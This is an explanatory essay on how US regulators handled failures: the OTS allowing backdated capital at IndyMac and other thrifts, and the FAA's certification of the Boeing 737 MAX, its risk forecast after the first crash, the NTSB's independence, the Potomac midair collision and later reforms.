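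The FDIC got a wrong account too. Its spokesman said in ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* that the OTS notified it on 10 May of an $18 million promise that IndyMac could count. According to ProPublica, the OTS mentioned this only after the FDIC asked why IndyMac's filing was late. When the FDIC took over the failed bank in July, it discovered that the promise did not exist. Whoever spoke to the FDIC may have believed the promise was real, as the deputy director apparently did.

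Such a small sum did not cause a $32 billion bank to fail. John Reich, the OTS's director, argued in December 2008 that IndyMac's brokered deposits were shrinking anyway, from $6.3 billion on 11 May to $5.2 billion on 27 June. But ProPublica found that IndyMac was replacing them by offering some of the highest interest rates in the country, which a bank below the threshold could not have done. Its uninsured deposits grew by $91 million between the end of March and the end of June, and people who deposited more than the insured limit of $100,000 in that period lost most of the excess.

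The OTS could also have acted in May without catching the false entry. IndyMac disclosed in its quarterly filing that recent downgrades of its mortgage securities would have cut its capital ratio to 9.27%. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that this was reason enough to reclassify the bank at once. The OTS did not reclassify it until 1 July, ten days before closing it.

### Five more thrifts

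When the inspector general asked about similar cases, the OTS searched its files and eventually reported five others. The inspector general judged the accounting wrong in all six cases, including IndyMac's, but did not name the other five thrifts because they were still in business.

| Thrift | Money arrived | Booked to | What the OTS did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | 9 May 2008 | 31 March 2008 | A regional director approved it in advance |
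| Thrift 1 | 5 August 2008 | 30 June 2008 | The senior deputy director ordered it |
| Thrift 2 | 29 July 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Staff objected in advance, but the OTS let it stand |
| Thrift 3 | 23 July 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Staff learned of it in December, too late to require a correction |
| Thrift 4 | 11 January 2007 | 31 December 2006 | Examiners objected, but a manager accepted it |
| Thrift 5 | 17 October and 20 November 2007 | 30 September 2007 | The OTS made the thrift reverse it |

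At Thrift 1, the regulator suggested the backdating. The OTS had told this thrift in July 2008 to hold capital of 15%, well above the usual threshold. On 4 August the senior deputy director, Scott Polakoff, told regional staff to ask the parent company for money and to count it as of 30 June. A regional official told the inspector general's staff that the regional director had warned Polakoff there was no signed promise, and that Polakoff was willing to accept that. American Banker's *Treasury IG Faults OTS for Allowing Backdating* cited sources who identified the thrift as BankUnited, a Florida lender that failed on the day the inspector general published these findings. Polakoff declined to comment. He had become the OTS's acting director early in 2009, and the Treasury Secretary had removed him in March pending a review of the affair.

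Some OTS staff knew the rule long before IndyMac's call. In spring 2007 an examiner and a regional accountant wrote that Thrift 4's payment should not count. The examiner in charge replied that headquarters took the same view unless there was a board resolution or a signed promise. A field manager overruled them after hearing from the parent company's lawyer and accountants. In July 2008 another regional accountant explained the rule to the examiners of Thrift 2, whose finance chief had warned that losing well-capitalized status could set off a liquidity crisis. The thrift backdated the payment anyway, and the OTS did not make it correct its accounts.

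Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the conduct of the agency as a whole, though an individual manager could have been honestly mistaken. The Treasury Office of Inspector General itself told the Treasury Secretary in December 2008 that accounting literature gave the practice limited support.

### Forty examiners

The OTS also had enough staff at IndyMac. It examined the bank every year from 2001, sending between 12 and 40 examiners at a time. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), it rated IndyMac a 2 until January 2008, apart from a brief downgrade in 2001.

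The examiners had found many problems that did not fit this rating. The Treasury Office of Inspector General compared their working papers with the formal reports that the OTS sent to the bank and found that some problems appeared only in the papers. In 2001, for example, examiners found that property valuations in IndyMac's home-building division were inflated and broke professional standards. They told the bank in conversation and in memos, but the OTS left the problem out of the formal report. In 2007 an examiner noted valuations by people who had never visited the property, and the OTS did not require the bank to do anything about them.

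In other cases the OTS examined problems late or dropped its objections. In 2005 IndyMac's own auditors criticised the division that bought loans in bulk from other lenders, and its outside auditor did so in 2006. The OTS first examined the division in 2007, the year IndyMac closed it. For several years the OTS also complained that IndyMac defined "subprime" loans too narrowly. A wider definition would have forced the bank to hold more capital. In 2004 the OTS accepted the narrow definition to simplify matters for IndyMac.

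The western director and the examiners told the inspector general that their supervision had been adequate and that the housing collapse had caused the failure. Their defense had some merit, because many lenders and supervisors expected house prices to hold up. But one OTS examiner wrote to another at the time that rising prices had been "a wonderful deodorant" for sloppy lending. In March 2008 FDIC analysts calculated that IndyMac needed at least $2 billion of new money to survive, yet in June the OTS still did not have IndyMac on its list of problem thrifts.

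The OTS lowered IndyMac's rating to 3 in January 2008. Under its own guidance, formal action was the default for a thrift with that rating if its condition was deteriorating fast, but formal action is public. In April the examiner in charge thought investors should know how poor the bank's earnings were, but feared that a public order would stop the bank from raising capital. A regional manager answered that publicity should not decide the matter. The OTS still took no enforcement action of any kind until June, when it made a confidential agreement with the bank. It presented a public order on 3 July but never executed it, and closed IndyMac on 11 July.

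### How the backdating came to light

An Ernst & Young working paper recorded the call of 9 May. After IndyMac failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, went through Ernst & Young's papers. The paper recording the call reached the FDIC's inspector general, who passed it to Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, because his office was already reviewing the failure. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, asked for an inquiry, and in December 2008 Thorson told him the paper was essentially accurate. Four days later Senator Grassley, who had chaired the Vioxx hearing, published letters from Thorson and the OTS.

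Exposure must have looked unlikely in May, because the only outsider on the call was the auditor, which had accepted the entry. But the auditor's only justification for signing off was the OTS's approval, so the auditor had good reason to record it. If IndyMac had survived, other agencies would probably never have read the file.

### What the OTS said

On the day it closed IndyMac, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) blamed Senator Charles Schumer. He had released a letter on 26 June questioning whether the bank would survive, and depositors withdrew $1.55 billion over the next two weeks. *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008) called the run the immediate cause of the closure and quoted OTS director John Reich as "troubled by any interference in the regulatory process", although he admitted that the bank was already in distress.

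The run determined when IndyMac failed, but the bank would probably have failed anyway. The western director told the inspector general that an investment firm considering putting about $1 billion into the bank had lost interest after Schumer's letter. When the inspector general's staff asked the firm, its managing principal said the firm had never been seriously interested and the letter had not affected its decision.

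The OTS also had staff from its Midwest region conduct an internal "lessons learned" review, so that the western office would not be judging itself. Their 41-page report, finished in September 2008, again named the run as the immediate cause, but it also criticised IndyMac's risky loans and advised supervisors to take timely, documented enforcement action. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found the review useful but not independent, and thought it focused too much on the shortage of cash and too little on the reckless growth that had caused the shortage. The inspector general lists lessons from the review, none of which concerns the backdating.

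When the backdating became public in December, Reich called it "a relatively small factor" in the failure. The OTS removed Dochow from his post, but Polakoff gave no reason in his memo to staff and wrote that he was "pleased to announce" Dochow's new assignment in Washington, according to American Banker.

In January 2009, Reich conceded more in a letter to the new Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner. He wrote that the $18 million should not have counted and that the OTS had found four similar cases. Bloomberg obtained the letter through a freedom of information request, and its *OTS Says IndyMac, 4 Thrifts Allowed to Restate Capital Levels* (2009) quoted him as saying that the OTS "fully appreciates its potential impact on the reputation of the agency". But he denied that the OTS "regularly" allowed backdating. He also gave a chronology suggesting that the FDIC had known of the $18 million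 in May and had not objected, but the chronology left out what the FDIC had not been told.

Reich had retired by the time the full findings appeared in May 2009. In *Statement of Former OTS Director John Reich*, he called them "old news". He said he had known nothing of the individual cases, and that six thrifts were less than 1% of the roughly 825 the OTS supervised. An OTS spokesman told American Banker that the cases came down to "pieces of paper in a file", because each entry would have been acceptable with a signed promise. The inspector general answered that no valid promise had existed when the quarter ended, so the accounts misled everyone who relied on them, including the regulator.

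These statements roughly follow Hood's staged retreat. The OTS first blamed others, then admitted an error but called it small. It admitted the backdating only after outsiders had the evidence. In its favour, it looked for further cases when asked and reported them, including one that its second-in-command had ordered.

### The review that the law requires

Federal law required a review of IndyMac's supervision, so no one at the OTS or the Treasury had to choose to hold one. Section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, added by Congress in 1991 and now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, requires a material loss review whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must write it within six months of the loss becoming apparent. The review must explain why the bank's problems led to the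 loss, examine the agency's supervision, and recommend ways to prevent another such loss. It must also cover whether the agency imposed the restrictions that the law prescribes as a bank's capital falls.

The law also lets anyone request the report. The agency cannot remove its internal deliberations or most information about the bank, which freedom of information law would otherwise let it withhold. Trade secrets and customers' names stay confidential.

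An agency can fail to learn from a compulsory review. In April 2008 the same inspector general had reviewed NetBank, another OTS thrift, and criticised the OTS for delaying formal action after lowering the bank's rating to 3. The OTS agreed to remind examiners of its guidance. IndyMac also had a rating of 3 then, but it did not receive its first formal order until more than two months later.

The trigger can also miss the failure of a very large bank. Washington Mutual, the OTS's largest thrift, had $307 billion of assets, nearly ten times as much as IndyMac, when the OTS closed it in September 2008. The FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion. The insurance fund lost nothing, so the law required no review. Even a loss might not have triggered one, because the threshold at the time was the greater of $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, which was about $6.1 billion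 for Washington Mutual.

The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC chose to investigate anyway, and in April 2010 they published findings that would not have become public through section 38(k). OTS examiners had criticised Washington Mutual's lending standards since at least 2003, yet the thrift kept a rating of 2 until 2008. Examiners said it was hard to lower the rating while the thrift was making money, although under the OTS's own guidance profits were not enough to justify a good rating. The OTS also relied on the thrift's computer system to record whether the thrift had fixed the problems that examiners found. Thorson reported that his staff could not tell from that system whether some of the 545 findings made between 2003 and 2007 had been resolved.

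In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished the OTS and changed the size of loss that triggers a compulsory review. The loss had to exceed $200 million in 2010 and 2011, $150 million in 2012 and 2013, and $50 million from 2014. An inspector general who expects more than 30 reviews in a year can raise the threshold to $75 million for that year. The change exempted many small failures and helped to reduce the FDIC Office of Inspector General's load of compulsory reviews substantially, as that office reported in 2012. But for any bank with more than $2.5 billion of assets, $50 million is lower than the old threshold of 2% of assets. The loss from Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 easily exceeded it.

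Inspectors general must now also list smaller losses every six months and say whether anything unusual about them deserves a full review, but this duty too applies only when the fund loses money. The U.S. Code shows no amendment to the section since 2010, so if a bank the size of Washington Mutual failed today and a buyer kept the fund from losing money, the law would still not require anyone to examine the bank's supervisor.

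### Capture, reputation or buying time

The years of lenient supervision fit capture better than concern for reputation. The OTS accepted assurances from IndyMac's managers despite their record of not keeping them. It went further with Washington Mutual, letting the thrift draft its own corrective resolution in March 2008. Dochow approved the resolution over the concerns of two colleagues who wanted specific remedies. In August the OTS dropped a planned outside review of the thrift's board at the thrift's request. An agency concerned only with looking competent would have had good reason to be harder on both banks before they failed. Fees may have encouraged the leniency, but no document from the time shows an official weighing them.

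Other evidence is ambiguous. In 2007 the OTS refused to let FDIC examiners see Washington Mutual's home loan files, which shielded both the thrift and the OTS's own rating of it from scrutiny. The order to backdate at Thrift 1 does not look like a favour to the industry, since the OTS was demanding that the parent put in real money.

Officials may also have wanted to give IndyMac time to find investors. If they believed it still could, keeping it above a capital threshold for one more quarter might have seemed responsible. The examiner's worry in April about scaring off capital suggests the same motive. But fear of a run could justify withholding information from the public, but not from the FDIC, which would bear the loss and had the legal right to decide whether IndyMac could keep taking brokered deposits.

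Concern for its reputation explains the OTS's statements after July 2008 better than it explains the call of 9 May. Dochow's reasons for agreeing to the backdating remain unknown. The inspector general wrote in December 2008 that a separate inquiry into the motive was under way, according to HousingWire's *IndyMac probe uncovers backdated cash infusion*. The report of May 2009 describes how the backdated entry helped IndyMac but makes no finding about why Dochow agreed to it. He had retired by then.

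## The FAA, the 737 MAX and the independent crash investigator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft, pilots and airlines, left a much clearer record of its reasoning than the OTS did at IndyMac. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Five weeks later, on 3 December, FAA staff estimated that a flaw in the aircraft's flight-control software would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software and did not publish the estimate. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

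### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate from the FAA for its design and an airworthiness certificate confirming that the individual aircraft matches that design. For both, the FAA relies on delegation, handing checking work to the manufacturer's own employees. The manufacturer still pays these engineers, but they act for the FAA when they review a test or approve a part.

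The practical case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the government could not easily hire enough people to repeat their work. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, traces the practice back about a century. For most of that time the FAA and its predecessors supervised individual engineers. In the 2000s the FAA moved to Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole unit inside the company and mainly checks how the unit is run. An advisory group of industry representatives that the FAA set up in 2012 pressed for more delegation. By early 2021 the FAA's Boeing office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf, or about 60 each.

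Flying became safer even with delegation. Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to the same Senate report. But delegation makes the FAA depend on the manufacturer for information, and with the MAX, some of the most important information never reached the people who needed it.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX is a version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines change how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could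 repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

The FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but later delegated the final approval back to Boeing, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reported in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful during flight tests. The FAA's test pilots and engineers knew about the change. But key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not, according to the inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Boeing's hazard assessment still listed the old limits.

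In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

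*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers began asking detailed questions in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from Boeing's documents how MCAS affected the aircraft's safety. FAA managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when the second aircraft crashed.

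Until October 2018, the FAA was silent about MCAS mostly out of ignorance. It had approved the removal of MCAS from the manual, but the specialists who might have objected did not know how powerful the software had become. The agency is responsible for having arranged its oversight in a way that let it miss this change.

### Pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA

Some Boeing engineers approve work on the FAA's behalf, which may require them to delay their employer's product. Investigators call a company's attempts to push these engineers towards approval "undue pressure". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they had perceived such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, about half thought managers would not act on safety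 concerns, and about a third named fear of retaliation as a reason for not reporting them.

Richard Kucera, an engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation, told the Senate committee that he had to both prepare engines for tests and conduct the tests for the FAA, which he said "would cross a line that should not be crossed". The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. A survey of perceived pressure suggests that some of those who knew about problems had reason to keep them from the FAA, though it does not measure how many unsafe parts Boeing's engineers approved because of that pressure.

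FAA managers also overruled the agency's own specialists. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, gave two examples at a hearing in December 2019. In the first, seven FAA analysts wanted Boeing to move or protect the MAX's rudder controls because debris from a burst engine might cut them. Seven more people at two levels of review agreed, but one manager overruled all 14. In the second, managers had rejected a specialist's advice to put the Boeing 787's lithium battery in a steel box. After two battery fires, the FAA grounded the 787 and required the box.

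Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA in August 2019, answered that the process encourages debate and that managers are experts too, sometimes with a broader view. That fairly describes how most technical organisations work. The battery case counts against his answer only because the specialist turned out to be right, and nobody has published a count of the cases in which the manager was right.

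### The forecast of 3 December 2018

After the Indonesian crash, which involved the airline Lion Air, the FAA applied its standard method for judging the risk from a known fault. The method combines estimates of how often the fault will occur, how often it will lead to a crash and how many people will die. In simplified form:

expected crashes = number of times the fault occurs × share of crews who fail to cope

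The analysts assumed that the future fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated wrongly. They predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's 30 to 40 years of flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That is roughly one crash every two years. Any result above 0.02 obliges the FAA to issue at least an airworthiness directive, a binding order to an aircraft's owners and operators.

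The forecast assumed that Boeing would never repair the fleet, but the FAA expected a repair by July 2019. Rough arithmetic gives the risk before then. If one crew in 100 fails to handle the fault, 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 faults. Spread over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, that is about one fault per aircraft every 94 years. Airlines had about 240 MAX aircraft at the time of the first crash and 387 by the second. An average of 350 aircraft flying for eight months would have about 2.5 faults before the repair.

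| Share of crews who fail | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.25 |

On the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the repair was about one in 40. An official who believed this might have thought it reasonable to leave the aircraft in service, though the risk was high by the usual standards of air travel. If half of all crews failed, another crash before July was more likely than not.

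In December 2018 the FAA knew of two flights on which the fault had occurred, both by the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days. On the first, an off-duty pilot sitting in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The second flight had no off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and it crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed to handle the fault, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would have been about 2%.

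Two flights are too few to establish the true rate, and the FAA would probably not have studied the fault without a crash. Neither crew had received the warning that the FAA issued after the crash, so warned crews might have done better. But they would have had to do about 50 times better to match the FAA's assumption.

Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian how an analyst might arrive at such a number. For a different aircraft problem, he asked several FAA pilots how often crews would fail, got very different answers and settled on one in 100 as a reasonable middle figure. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The FAA has not explained publicly how its analysts chose the figure for the MAX.

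### What the FAA told pilots and the public

The FAA had already warned pilots. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, it sent airlines an emergency directive, which it published on 6 December as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). The directive identified an "unsafe condition" in which a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, which might lead to loss of altitude and "possible impact with terrain". It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, at an estimated $85 per aircraft, and described this as interim action.

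The published text did not mention the forecast of 15 crashes, but an FAA official had signed the text on 21 November, before the analysis existed. The stronger criticism is that the FAA did not add the forecast later. The public first saw the forecast on 11 December 2019, when DeFazio's committee released it.

The directive also deliberately left out MCAS. FAA engineers had named the system in a draft, but the agency deleted the reference. Dickson later told Congress that using the name could have confused crews in an emergency because it wasn't in the pilots' documents. It wasn't there because the FAA had let Boeing remove it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, told the committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS. She added that the symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway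 stabilizer, which made the problem slower to diagnose.

Boeing described MCAS to its airline customers on 10 November, after many had asked for information, and newspapers reported it within days. So well before the second crash, pilots could learn that MCAS existed, but not that the FAA expected it to cause more crashes even after the warning.

The FAA gave members of Congress a more reassuring account. On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, briefed DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. The FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". Its own analysis contradicted this. Staff had presented that analysis on 11 December 2018 to the Corrective Action Review Board, an FAA panel in Seattle that decides how to deal with safety problems. Bahrami later said he was not familiar with the details of the analysis, and the FAA has refused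 to tell the committee which senior officials knew of it. He may therefore have made an honest mistake because his staff had not told him the key figure.

The FAA did not ground the MAX immediately after the second crash either. It waited three days, until 13 March, by which time every other major regulator had grounded the plane. Walsh's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reported that officials overruled engineers who wanted to ground it at once. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, based on the same inspector general's report, said that officials were waiting for more detailed flight data. Both can be true, since the engineers had argued against waiting for data.

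### The FAA's defence

The FAA said in December 2019 that it had used the analysis to validate its decision to warn pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*. By the FAA's account, the forecast showed that a warning was necessary, the FAA had already issued one, and Boeing was working on the permanent repair. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. Dickson, who was not at the FAA at the time, said that "immediate aggressive action was being taken", as quoted by Aerospace America.

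The analysis could not show that the warning was enough, because it assumed that 99 in 100 crews would follow the warning successfully. The FAA would have needed to test that assumption separately, for instance by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the alarms a failed sensor sets off.

According to a briefing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the Ethiopian crew did cut power to the stabilizer, as the directive instructed, but they still crashed. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee and a pilot, pointed out that they were flying so fast that the stabilizer was hard to move by hand, and that they had switched the system back on. He thought the crew were overwhelmed, and he put much of the blame on the Ethiopian government, whose airline had placed them in the cockpit. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but the FAA had certified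 the MAX for airlines around the world, so its estimate needed to cover the crews those airlines employed.

Dickson also told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The full Indonesian report took a year. But in written answers after the hearing, he said the FAA knew after that crash that a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down, and that by the time of the directive it had decided to require a design change. The written answer fits the analysis better, because the analysis was about this fault.

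### Capture, thin staffing or reputation

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed regulatory capture. Bahrami had worked from 2013 to 2017 at the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group whose leadership includes Boeing officials. He told the committee's staff that what the FAA learned about MCAS after the first crash, including its reliance on one sensor, had raised no serious concerns for him because the design relied on pilots to intervene. His move between regulator and industry fits the committee's explanation, but he returned to the FAA four months after it certified the MAX. The FAA also made Boeing pay $12 million in 2015 to settle a series of enforcement cases. Boeing faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, but by December 2019 the FAA had not imposed any of that additional penalty.

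A shortage of expertise explains the poor forecast better than capture does. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an outside review ordered by Congress, found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method and no formal training course in it. It recommended independent peer review and better data on how crews behave.

The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with these reviewers. DeFazio's committee had published the analysis more than two years earlier, so secrecy was hardly the reason. Lawsuits over the crashes may have made the agency's lawyers cautious. After an earlier investigation, the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, concluded that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the inspector general's review of the crashes. Together with the refusal to say who knew of the forecast,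 this is the best evidence that the agency was protecting its reputation, but it all dates from after the second crash. No published document from the winter of 2018–19 shows an official considering how disclosure would look.

### An investigator outside the department

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two MAX crashes because the crashes happened there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads investigations of crashes in the United States, and proposals for an AI incident investigation board usually use it as their model.

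Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Investigators who found fault with the FAA therefore worked for the same department as the officials they criticised. A 1974 law made the board a separate agency. Congress reasoned that the board would often have to criticise other agencies and could do so properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" of them.

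The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. These rules protect the board from the transport department more than from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

The law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aviation accidents, so the FAA cannot prevent an investigation by declining to request one. NTSB investigators can enter a crash site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The FAA and the manufacturer usually join the investigation as parties, because they know the aircraft and the rules, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause. The board votes on the cause in public and publishes much of the evidence.

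Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Litigants can use the facts that investigators collect, but not the board's conclusions about cause. This keeps the board from becoming an expert witness for one side, and it gives companies and agencies less reason to dispute the wording of a report. For a company or agency deciding whether to disclose a failure, the investigation raises the chance of exposure, and the court rule slightly reduces the harm from admitting it. The rule burdens families, who must prove again in court what the board has already found.

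The NTSB can recommend changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft, write a rule, fine anyone or order the FAA to do so. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, stating whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The replies are public, and the NTSB grades them. An agency can lawfully reject good advice, but it leaves a record that journalists and legislators can quote after the next accident.

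People can die when the FAA rejects a recommendation from the NTSB. In 1972, when the NTSB was still part of the Department of Transportation, a cargo door burst open on a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. Instead of ordering a repair, the FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to deal with the problem. Two years later another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. The board has since become independent, which makes it freer to criticise the FAA, but it still cannot force a repair.

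### The near misses over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest US airline accident in more than 20 years.

Unlike in the MAX crashes, the FAA was responsible here for overseeing the safety of its own operation, because it runs the country's air traffic control and lays out the helicopter routes around the airport. One of these routes followed the Potomac River beneath the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. A helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could pass about 75 feet below a descending jet.

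In a preliminary report in March 2025, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of those occasions, an average of more than two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Airliners made about 944,000 take-offs and landings at the airport in that period.

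These counts are less certain than they look. The first estimates came from a national programme that pools safety data from airlines and other sources. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board that the initial and later estimates conflicted. The NTSB therefore formed a group, which she chaired, to establish what data existed, who could see it and how anyone had used it before the accident. Counts of near misses also depend heavily on the distance chosen. Two aircraft a mile apart may be in no danger if the pilots can see each other, so the 85 closest encounters are much stronger evidence of danger.

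Dickson had praised the same data programme to Congress in 2019 as one of the "crown jewels" of American aviation safety. It removes the names of airlines and crews so that companies will share information, including their mistakes, that they would otherwise keep to themselves. But outsiders must then rely on the FAA and its partners to notice patterns.

The NTSB published its conclusions in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) and in a final report of nearly 400 pages. It named three FAA failures in its finding of probable cause: the agency had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the routes and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also blamed failures by the Army. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said, "We should be angry, because for years,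 no one listened," according to Skores and Muntean of CNN.

The failure to review data looks more like neglect than concealment, because an agency that does not analyse its near misses has no alarming total to hide. The ignored recommendations are more serious, because someone had pointed out the danger and others decided not to act. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the warnings were repeated and that the data had shown the risk increasing. The available findings do not establish whether officials feared for the agency's reputation, wanted to avoid a dispute with the Army or gave other work priority.

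In March 2025, six weeks after the accident killed 67 people, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous stretch of the route whenever aircraft were using runway 33 in either direction, and the FAA agreed. The board had no regular access to the near-miss data before the accident, and without an accident it had no reason to open a full investigation of the route. Its final report made 33 more recommendations, which the recipients may again accept or refuse.

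### From the 2020 reform to the door plug

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign its own advisers to them. It may not delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, a rule aimed at the main weakness in the certification of MCAS. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and their suppliers and requires an annual survey of the FAA's safety culture.

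The FAA was late with some of the reforms. The Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2021 that the agency had missed a September deadline to review whether it had enough engineers, and had not yet run the annual survey. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit, but two are still listed as open. One of these is to update the rule that lets manufacturers certify a new version of an old design partly under older standards.

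On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. This time the FAA acted within a day, grounding 171 aircraft. It then stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's head, said it was "time to re-examine the delegation of authority", and the FAA announced it was considering an independent third party to oversee Boeing's inspections.

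The FAA's quick response suggests that it had learned from 2019, though the decision was also easier this time because passengers had filmed the hole in the aircraft and nobody could blame the pilots. The FAA's earlier supervision of the factory had been much weaker. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* concluded that these processes "are not effective". The FAA accepted all 16 of the report's recommendations. In June 2025, the NTSB found that Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its workers had caused the accident, and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to it.

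The Corrective Action Review Board, the FAA panel that had received the forecast of 15 crashes, was in dispute again by 2025. In 2023, bird strikes on two MAX aircraft had triggered a device that protects a damaged engine, and smoke had entered the cabin of one and the cockpit of the other. The FAA's accident investigators wanted a temporary change to take-off procedures. The board refused because the change might add to pilots' workload and create other risks. According to AviationPros' 2026 report *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the inspector general found that the board had followed FAA policy but had not addressed all of the investigators' concerns. The investigators had complained that the risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement", a complaint similar to criticism of the 2018 forecast. The FAA agreed to the inspector general's recommendations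 but called the board's process "an effective tool". Airlines should finish installing the permanent repair by mid-2028.

Boeing employees still do certification work for the FAA, which renewed the company's authority for three years in May 2025. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In late September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA can now directly compare what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's find on aircraft from the same production lines.

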